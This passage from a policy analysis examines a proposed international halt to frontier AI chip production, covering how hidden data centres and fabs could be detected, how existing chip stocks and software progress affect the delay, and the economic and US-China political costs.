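Hidden data centres are much harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The most useful sign is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

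A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

A test of software that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to identify data centres from satellite images gives some support to the 10-megawatt figure. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very little evidence, and none was close to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

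Data centres are easier to recognise in a photograph than to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes searching news reports, permits and company documents, then checking satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 large sites in August 2026. However, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that obscure sites below 100 megawatts may escape notice and could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it.

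Electricity records are useful mainly as a second check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. An operator could also avoid the electricity company by generating power on site.

The computing power that fits within 10 megawatts is also rising. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, and projects that it will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in 2028. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt site could run about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and about 23,000 in 2028. A production halt would help by stopping factories from supplying ever more efficient chips to hidden sites.

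All these estimates assume the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They also estimate that outsiders may be unable to identify the owners of around a million chips, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

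At 40 per cent efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100s could train the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example in about three and a half months, and one with 100,000 could do it in about ten and a half days. The smaller site would reach the Institute's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as computing needs fall. They think control of new chips will hold up better, because so few companies make them and inspectors could track each chip from the fab to a monitored site. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. If control of new chips were reliable, inspectors would also need to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Secret fabs would become more practical as computing needs fell, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain larger and easier to find than the data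 centres that would matter by then.

This is a reasonable judgement about secret fabs, but it does not cover diversion from a known fab, where a few boxes of wafers could supply a large cluster. The paper also leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. It does not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the effects of deliberate concealment as very uncertain.

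### Inspectors inside the laboratories

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an article for AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety argue that checking AI development needs no new technology. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of every computing job, visit data centres and question staff. AI systems could search the records for anything suspicious.

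This would make it much easier to tell permitted work from forbidden work. An inspector who can read the code and question an engineer does not have to infer a job's purpose from its electricity use. Choussat and Khoja think inspectors could even enforce limits on particular kinds of post-training, or on AI systems that do AI research. They compare hiding a large training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison seems fair for a large run at a company that has opened its records. Small experiments would be easier to miss, particularly since they suggest that inspectors concentrate on the jobs that use the most computing power.

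They argue less convincingly that inspections would add little risk to trade secrets, because states can already steal them from AI companies. But theft takes effort and may yield only part of what a spy wants, whereas inspectors would have organised access to almost everything. If the agreement collapsed, each country could use what it had learned to speed up its own work.

The bigger problem is that inspectors can enter only the laboratories they know about. A government could let them into every private AI company and still run a separate project at a military site. Choussat and Khoja acknowledge this gap and would close it by comparing the main chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that known projects declare, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. Their plan therefore relies on the same concentrated supply chain as a production halt, and the records would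 have to cover chips sold years before the agreement as well as new ones.

### Comparing the two tasks

The table compares the production of frontier AI chips with training, using figures from this section and earlier ones.

| | Chip factory | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Nearly 30 main sites outside China, including memory, packaging and equipment makers | 75 large AI sites tracked by Epoch AI; hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts and thousands of smaller ones |
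| Size | Several football pitches of cleanroom for a large fab; much less for a small secret line | About 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100s; less at each site if the run is spread out |
| Mobility | Very low: a single EUV machine weighs about 200 tons | High: an operator can pause a run, copy the files and continue elsewhere |
| Time to build | Several years for a new leading-edge fab | Months or years for a large data centre; almost none if the chips are already running |
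| Outward signs | Excavation, deliveries of gases and chemicals, thousands of staff | Cooling equipment, generators and substations at large sites; little to show what the chips are doing |
| Dual use | The same line can make phone chips, but the pattern on each wafer shows what it is making | The same chips do training and inference, and software decides which |
| Effect of falling computing needs | Smaller and older fabs become important | Smaller data centres become important, and satellites may miss those below about 10 megawatts |

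A fab that still makes phone chips is easier to check than a data centre that still runs existing models. A banned chip has to pass through months of production as a physical object, while a data centre can start a banned run within minutes. But inspectors need intrusive access to both. Supporters of a halt can exaggerate the difference by comparing a closed fab with a working data centre, but inspectors can also confirm fairly easily that a known data centre has no power.

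A production halt is therefore easier to verify than a limit on training. Successful inspections would show that factories had stopped adding frontier AI chips to the world's stock, but not whether the owners of existing chips were using them to answer users' questions or to train a more dangerous model. If an agreement is meant to prevent that training, governments will still have to find the existing chips and inspect how their owners use them.

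## What existing chips could still do

Even a perfectly verified production halt would leave developers with millions of working chips and researchers who keep finding ways to use them more efficiently. How much a halt would slow AI depends on how many chips exist, how quickly they fail, and whether software can keep improving without new hardware.

### How many chips there are and who has them

Koopmanschap and Barten, using a number from Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". The number is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because it matches Epoch AI's total in that unit for the end of 2025. The two counts can be quite different. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists both for each type of chip. In the first quarter of 2024, the listed shipments came to about 1.75 million chips, with the combined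 computing power of 920,000 H100s.

Newer chips reverse the ratio. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips (TPUs), shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Negotiators would need to know the number of chips as well as their computing power, because inspectors would have to find the physical chips.

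The stock is still growing fast. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If factories made 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. That would be 2.6 times the total a year earlier. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* also reports 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity over one year.

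Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, nearly 4 million of them in TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent. This excludes smuggled chips, which one estimate puts at more than 100,000 in 2024, and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. By location, 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

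Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located about 15 per cent of the stock when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their paper, and 44 per cent, across 86 sites, by September 2026.

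Many owners rent their chips out, so the leading developers appear in a different list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of them was using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
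| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025 and the other half to serve customers. At 40 per cent efficiency, the research half could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, roughly 80 times what the 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example would need.

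In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz argues that a halt would still be worthwhile because it would cap the size of training runs. He expects the most dangerous abilities to come from runs much larger than today's. He also expects a halt to hurt open-source developers, who depend on chips being easy to buy, more than the leading companies. But he puts the size of a frontier training cluster at 50,000 chips or more, and the stock at the end of 2025 was enough for 400 clusters of that size. The cap would therefore be far above the size of the runs that companies have carried out so far.

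### How fast the stock would shrink

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Its *AI Chip Sales* says this probably has little effect on them, because AI hardware generally lasts several years and most of the stock is new, though the exact lifespan is disputed.

Some of the best evidence on chip failures comes from Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty high-bandwidth memory. That is one failure for every 74 chips, equivalent to about 9 per cent a year. The figure probably overstates permanent losses, because technicians can repair or restart some chips.

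At a loss rate of 9 per cent a year, a stock of 52 million H100-equivalents would fall to about 33 million after five years and about 21 million after ten. At the five-year point, the world would still have more AI computing power than it had at the end of 2025.

If every chip instead lasted exactly six years, a halt at the end of 2026 would barely shrink the world's stock until 2029, and then most of it would disappear in 2031 and 2032. In practice, owners would try to keep their chips running longer. Companies retire working chips partly because newer ones do the same job with less electricity, and a halt would leave no newer ones to buy. Owners could also run chips more gently and take parts from broken servers. Waiting for the stock to wear out is therefore a poor way to get results within a decade.

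### A simple estimate of the delay

Progress depends on effective computing power, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Suppose software efficiency grows at a rate g and the stock of chips normally grows at a rate h. During a halt, the stock instead shrinks at a rate λ. These are continuous rates, so a rate of 1.10 means tripling every year (e^1.10 ≈ 3). To reach M times today's effective computing power, developers need

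ln M ÷ (g + h) years with normal production

ln M ÷ (g − λ) years during a halt

Dividing the second time by the first gives the factor by which a halt stretches the wait:

(g + h) ÷ (g − λ)

For example, if software efficiency triples each year (g = 1.10), the chip stock grows 2.3-fold a year (h = 0.83) and chips fail at 9 per cent a year (λ = 0.09), the factor is about 1.9. If software efficiency instead grows ninefold each year (g = 2.2), the factor is only about 1.4, because hardware then accounts for less of the progress.

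Chip growth has recently been slightly faster than in this example, at 2.6-fold a year, which makes h about 0.96. For software, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the usual reference. They analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This gives a g of about 1.0, with a range from 0.6 to 1.7.

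The table shows the factor for several values, with h at 0.96. A loss rate of 0.25 corresponds to an average chip life of four years.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | No chips lost | Loss rate 0.09 | Loss rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (g = 0.6) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 3-fold (g = 1.1) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5.5-fold (g = 1.7) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 9-fold (g = 2.2) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

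Software matters more than chip failures in most of the table, but the results also depend on how hardware is measured. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power, because newer chips are especially good at this work. If progress depends mainly on running agents, h is about 1.5, and the factor for threefold software growth rises from 2.0 to 2.6.

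One person in an online discussion of hardware pauses informally estimated that stopping all processor production would multiply the time to very powerful AI by 1.3 to 3, adding no more than a few years. The calculation above gives a similar range, but this is weak support because the person did not show how they reached the estimate and the range covers nearly every plausible case.

The length of the delay depends on how much more computing power the dangerous system needs. If software becomes three times as efficient each year and 9 per cent of chips are lost each year, a system that needs 100 times today's effective computing power would arrive after 4.6 years with a halt and 2.2 years without one. A system that needs only ten times today's level would arrive after 2.3 years instead of 1.1, a delay of about 14 months. Starting the halt a year late, when the stock of chips would be 2.6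 times as large, would shorten any delay by nearly a year.

The formula also treats the world's chips as a single pool, but one developer can gain computing power by renting a larger share of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace and with threefold software growth, OpenAI would reach 100 times its present effective computing power in about 1.9 years. If production stopped but OpenAI still quadrupled its chips in the first year by outbidding other users, it would reach that level in 3.2 years, rather than 4.6 years with no extra chips.

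Only one or two developers could do this. The five developers in the table of users already had between 38 and 51 per cent of the chips in operation, so together they could at most double or treble the number they use. They would also be bidding against one another. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, even though factories were producing more chips than ever.

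Chips would also keep coming into use for a while after a halt began. At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running. The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leave out unsold inventory held by Nvidia and other suppliers.

### Would software keep improving without new hardware?

The estimates so far assume that a halt would not affect software progress. This is the weakest part of the calculation, because researchers use chips to find and test better methods. If a halt halved software progress from its usual rate of 1.1, the factor would rise from 2.0 to 4.5. If it cut progress to a quarter of that rate, the factor would be about 11, and the halt would come close to stopping AI progress.

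Experiments use a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and finds the same pattern at other developers. Experiments would continue during a halt, but developers could run more or larger ones only if they moved chips away from serving customers.

Some software gains also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published research brought the total to under a hundredfold.

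Most of the remaining improvement came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power, so much of the measured software progress happened only because developers were also building larger models.

A hundredfold gain over those 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year (g = 0.42). At that rate, a halt would make the wait about four times as long. But this result depends heavily on one unusually important invention, the transformer. Developers already have it and already train at a scale where its advantage is large, and they would keep both during a halt. Nobody knows whether the next important methods will depend as much on scale.

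*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, is more favourable to the case for a halt. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper combines these trends with a model in which spending on computing power also produces better algorithms, and concludes that time horizons grow in proportion to computing power. In this model, if OpenAI's hardware grew only as fast as the company was projecting, agents that can reliably do month-long tasks would arrive seven years later than if the past trend in time horizons simply continued.

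The same model implies that a complete halt would eventually bring progress almost to a stop. The data give only limited support for this conclusion, because the two trends rose together and the data cannot show what would have happened if one had stopped. The model also assumes that AI systems could not improve software fast enough to keep progress going on their own.

More recent evidence points the other way. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, after its first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss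 to the computing power used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

Hardware growth alone probably doesn't explain this acceleration. OpenAI's computing power had already been quadrupling every year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected another year at about the same pace. Unless OpenAI moved a much larger share of its chips to pretraining, most of the acceleration must have come from better methods or data.

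The sevenfold figure cannot go directly into the formula, because loss does not fall in proportion to effective computing power. But it suggests that g is now well above its historical value of 1.1, at least at OpenAI. If g reached 4, the factor would fall to about 1.3. However, OpenAI's researchers made these gains while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, and they might have made less progress with a fixed supply.

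Another reason to expect software progress to continue is that many of the innovations in leading models needed only small experiments on a few chips. A company with a million chips can run a huge number of these experiments at once. It would run short of chips for large experiments first.

Software progress would probably continue at more than half its usual rate for the first few years of a halt, then slow further as researchers ran out of ideas they could test on existing chips. A slowdown by a factor of about 2 is a reasonable central estimate for the early period. A slowdown by a factor of 4 or more is plausible for a longer halt, but only if AI systems do not take over much of the research.

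### AI systems as researchers

A fixed stock of chips could run a very large number of AI researchers. At 40 per cent efficiency, one H100 could produce about 500 tokens a second with the 400-billion-weight model, so a million H100s could run 10 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. Real systems are much less efficient when they generate text, because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Even at 4 per cent efficiency, the chips could run a million copies, far more than the number of people who work on frontier models. Better software would allow the same chips to run more copies, or more capable ones.

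AI systems that do AI research could create a feedback loop, in which they improve the software and the improved software does more research. Eth and Davidson (2025) examine this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If doubling total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. If efficiency less than doubles, each round brings a smaller gain and progress slows.

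AI systems that do research would still have to run experiments, and would need some of the same chips to run themselves. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can easily replace the other and close to 0 when both are needed in fixed proportions.

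Their main calculation gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean that extra AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, the elasticity was about 0. In that case, a million AI researchers with no extra chips would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

The data cover only four companies and a period in which people did nearly all the research, so they cannot settle the question, which is the most important uncertainty for a production halt. If experiments are the bottleneck, a halt becomes more effective as AI takes over research, because chips are then the only scarce input. If they are not, governments would need to start a halt before AI systems can do most of the research, since afterwards the existing chips might be enough for very rapid progress.

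### Compute overhang

Critics often object that a pause would only postpone progress, which would then come all at once. Unused resources build up during a pause, and developers can exploit them quickly when it ends. This unused room for progress is called a compute overhang. A sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady improvement, because governments and safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of ability.

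Christiano raised a version of this objection when he warned of faster catch-up after a Western training pause if factories kept making chips. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he suggested that governments might instead limit how fast the effective computing power behind frontier models grows, which would give society a smoother path. The following calculation shows why it matters whether a pause also covers hardware.

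Suppose a pause lasts three years, the stock of chips normally grows 2.6-fold a year, and software efficiency triples each year under every policy:

| Policy | Change in chips | Change in software efficiency | Unused room at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause, chip production continues | 18-fold increase | 27-fold increase | About 475-fold |
| Production halt, training continues | 24 per cent decrease | 27-fold increase, put to use along the way | Little |
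| Production halt and training pause | 24 per cent decrease | 27-fold increase | About 21-fold |

The figures are probably too high for the two policies that stop training, because researchers who cannot run large models would find fewer improvements. But the difference between the two policies is large and comes entirely from hardware. A production halt prevents companies from stockpiling chips that they could start using as soon as a training pause ended.

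Under a production halt alone, developers would keep training on existing chips and use each software improvement as they found it. Few improvements would go unused, but AI progress would continue, which is the halt's main weakness. Some software overhang would still remain. Researchers might develop methods that work well only with more chips than already exist, and each chip made after the halt ended could do many times as much work as one could before it. With a 27-fold gain in software efficiency, a million new H100-equivalents would do the work that 27 million did before the halt.

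Knaan Harpaz replies that governments could lift a halt in small steps. This is a good answer for chips, because factories take months to restart, and governments could raise production quotas slowly and stop if something went wrong. A training pause is harder to end gradually, because companies already have the chips and could ignore a limit that rises only a little each year.

The reply is weaker for software, because nobody can release algorithms gradually once researchers have published or leaked them. It also assumes that governments end the halt deliberately. If the agreement collapsed because one country left, each country would probably restart its factories as fast as possible and use every improvement it had saved up.

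### Limits on existing chips

Most supporters of a halt therefore also want rules for existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose moving all AI chips to monitored sites, where inspectors would have continuing physical access. If inspections left doubt about what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

Of the eight proposals reviewed, only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft includes moving existing chips into monitored sites. Four would require an authority's approval before large training runs, and four include a switch to disable chips remotely.

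The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how much time such rules could add. If software efficiency triples each year, switching off half of the world's chips would add about eight months, and switching off 90 per cent would add about 2.3 years. If efficiency grows ninefold each year, switching off 90 per cent would add just over one year. These delays are modest because software progress makes up for the lost chips fairly quickly.

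A cap on training runs could achieve much more. The Institute's limit is 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI could do about 3,000 times that many in 100 days with the chips it used for research in 2025. Making up that difference would take more than seven years if software efficiency tripled each year, and between three and four if it grew ninefold each year. The limit would have to fall over time because better software would let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations.

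The Institute's draft would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. If that research slowed to half its usual rate, a production halt would make the wait about 4.5 times as long, instead of twice as long. That is a much larger effect than switching off half the chips would have. But this research can be done in small experiments, which are the hardest activity for inspectors to detect.

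Strict limits on existing chips would also hold back safety research, because researchers would have far fewer chips to work with if governments switched most of them off. Knaan Harpaz expects the chips already in use to be enough for years of research into how models work and how to control them, without any larger training runs. An agreement could reserve some monitored sites for safety research, but inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody used those sites to build more capable models.

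## What a halt would cost and whether governments would accept it

A production halt would close one of the world's most profitable industries during a boom. Most of the governments that would have to order the halt have companies, workers and tax revenue that depend on that industry.

### The sales that would stop

Nvidia would lose nearly all its business under a halt. It took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 93 per cent of it from data-centre products, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At this rate, it would lose about $430 billion in sales a year. Other designers, such as Google and AMD, probably supply a little under a third of the world's new AI computing power. If their chips cost half as much as Nvidia's per unit of computing power, the combined loss would be roughly $520 billion in sales a year.

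That total already includes most of what TSMC and the memory makers earn from AI chips, because the designers pay them out of their own sales. TSMC is much less exposed than Nvidia. It said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC expected its revenue to grow by about 44 per cent in 2026, which would bring it to around $176 billion. If sales of AI accelerators doubled that year, they would bring in $44 billion, a quarter of the total. TSMC could survive losing that revenue, but it would have far too many factories. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan alone over the next few years.

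The memory makers could lose more than their AI sales. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won between July and September (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier. No company can expand its fabs that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. HBM helps keep those prices up because it needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. If a halt ended HBM production, the same fabs could make much more ordinary memory, and the price of nearly everything SK Hynix sells would fall.

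A halt would affect South Korea's whole economy. Exports are equivalent to about half of the economy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026), and chips made up 51.8 per cent of November's exports, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. The country exported $63 billion of chips that month, up from about $17 billion a year earlier. If a halt returned chip exports to the earlier level, total exports would fall by 38 per cent.

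Taiwan's government expects the economy to grow by 13.28 per cent in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, and attributes this to demand for AI infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). The gains are concentrated among AI-related suppliers, according to a Taiwanese institute cited in EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). A halt would hurt these companies first, and then the builders, landlords and tax offices that depend on them.

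Lost sales overstate the loss to the world as a whole. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so products that sell for $430 billion cost it about $108 billion to make. Most of the rest is profit, and buyers such as Microsoft and Meta would keep their money if they could not buy the chips. The world would lose the services that the new chips would have provided, along with the output of any workers and machines left idle. Nobody has a credible estimate of the value of those services.

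### Share prices and debt

On 15 October 2026, TSMC reported that its quarterly profit had risen by 69 per cent. Its shares fell the same day in a wider sell-off of AI stocks (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*), although the company had not lost a day's production. A halt would cause a much larger fall, most of which would reflect investors' estimates of chipmakers' lost profits. Adding the fall in share prices to those lost profits would therefore count the same loss twice.

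A crash would still do some damage of its own. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz puts the value of the S&P 500 companies with medium or high exposure to AI at about $20 trillion in early 2026. If those companies' shares fell 40 per cent, shareholders would lose $8 trillion on paper. Economists commonly estimate that households cut spending by two to four cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. If households bore the whole loss, they would spend $160 billion to $320 billion less a year, enough to help cause a recession.

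Debt is more dangerous because a borrower who defaults can bring down lenders that have nothing to do with AI. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank of England considered AI borrowing a growing risk to the financial system.

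A halt would affect these debts unevenly. A half-built data centre with no chips to put in it might be nearly worthless, and its lenders could lose most of their money. A data centre already full of chips would become more valuable, since nobody could build a newer one to compete with it. The five companies above own most of the world's AI computing power, so they would lose on their unfinished sites but gain on their existing chips, and they might resist a halt less than Nvidia would.

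### Science, medicine and consumer electronics

A halt would harm scientific computing only gradually, as existing machines aged, and governments could reduce the harm by reserving some existing chips for research. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that was the world's fastest when it opened in 2024, has about 44,000 accelerators. At its 2025 rate, the industry produces that much AI computing power in less than a day and a half. The world's scientific computers would need only a small fraction of the chips that companies now use for chatbots and other commercial services.

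The harm from slower progress in AI itself is harder to avoid. If better models would have led to new medicines, some patients would get them later, and others would die waiting. A halt that doubled the time needed to reach the next level of ability would delay such benefits by years. Exempting hospitals would not prevent this, because the better models would not have been trained. Supporters therefore have to argue that the danger justifies the delay.

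Most consumers might benefit at first. Memory makers have limited their output of ordinary memory as they expanded HBM, according to *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026), and the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November. A halt would free HBM capacity to make memory for phones and laptops. Buyers of the fastest gaming cards would lose out. Later, phone processors might also improve more slowly, because sales of AI chips help pay for each new generation of TSMC's technology.

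### Who would need compensation

Nvidia's shareholders would have the largest claim to compensation. Replacing the company's profit at its current rate would cost about $260 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what the United States spends on its armed forces. Governments seldom pay compensation on this scale when they ban a product. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed a brewer nothing after its ban on brewing reduced the value of his brewery from $10,000 to $2,500. Foreign investors might still sue under investment treaties, so an agreement would have to rule out such claims.

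The case for paying suppliers is stronger because many have built factories to fill firm orders. Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has long-term contracts with 14 large customers, usually for five years and secured with deposits. These contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. If governments ordered a halt without saying who should bear the losses, customers would demand their deposits back, suppliers would demand payment, and the courts could take years to decide.

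Engineers would need pay too, partly to discourage them from taking their skills to a country outside the agreement. Taiwan and South Korea would want money for lost tax revenue. Some of the money could come from the windfall to owners of existing chips. A levy of ten cents for each hour an H100-equivalent could operate would raise about $46 billion a year from a stock of 52 million, roughly equal to the estimate of TSMC's AI revenue above. The levy would be small compared with the typical H100 rental price of two or three dollars an hour.

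Knaan Harpaz argues that governments should act soon because the cost of a halt keeps rising. He writes that a halt in 2023 would have cost tens of billions of dollars of venture capital. By 2025, AI investment accounted for 20 to 40 per cent of American economic growth, and Deutsche Bank warned that the country would be close to a recession without it. Harpaz expects stopping to become politically impossible, probably within a few years. A commenter on the essay doubted this, replying that it is not obvious how fast the costs are rising and that public concern about wages is growing too.

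The direct cost of a halt has risen. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, so replacing it would cost more than twice as much as in late 2025. But the cost could fall again if demand for AI chips collapsed. Fabs would already be idle, investors would already have taken their losses, and chipmakers might even welcome a government that paid them not to produce. Supporters of a halt would benefit from having a plan ready for a crash, though one might come too late or not at all.

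### What Washington and Beijing would gain and lose

According to Epoch AI, the United States has received 72 per cent of deliveries since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, a lead of about seven to one. The gap in new production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 chips to have about 26 times the total computing power of Huawei's. Not all of Nvidia's chips go to the United States, and China has other chipmakers, but the American lead will almost certainly grow for the next year or two if production continues.

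A freeze would therefore preserve the lead but stop it from widening, and the Trump administration wants it to widen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He also thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. An administration that believes this has little reason to accept a halt, since export controls already let it hold China back while American companies expand. A halt would appeal only to a government that fears its own companies' AI as well as China's.

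Knaan Harpaz argues that China would accept a halt. China has the weaker chip industry, and a country that is behind can gain from a mutual freeze that keeps the gap manageable. The Communist Party also cares most about staying in control, and it has damaged profitable companies such as Ant Group and Didi when they seemed to threaten that control. China introduced binding rules for generative AI in 2023, before any other country, and Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI posed unprecedented risks. China has also joined other arms-control and environmental treaties when doing so suited it.

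The production figures support part of this argument. If China expects to make one chip for every 26 of Nvidia's, it would do better to freeze the ratio at one to seven. But China's leaders seem to expect more from their chip industry. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200s it may buy under licence because it is trying to build its own chips. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as in the most optimistic forecast, China could be making more than 10 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, which a freeze agreed in 2027 would prevent.

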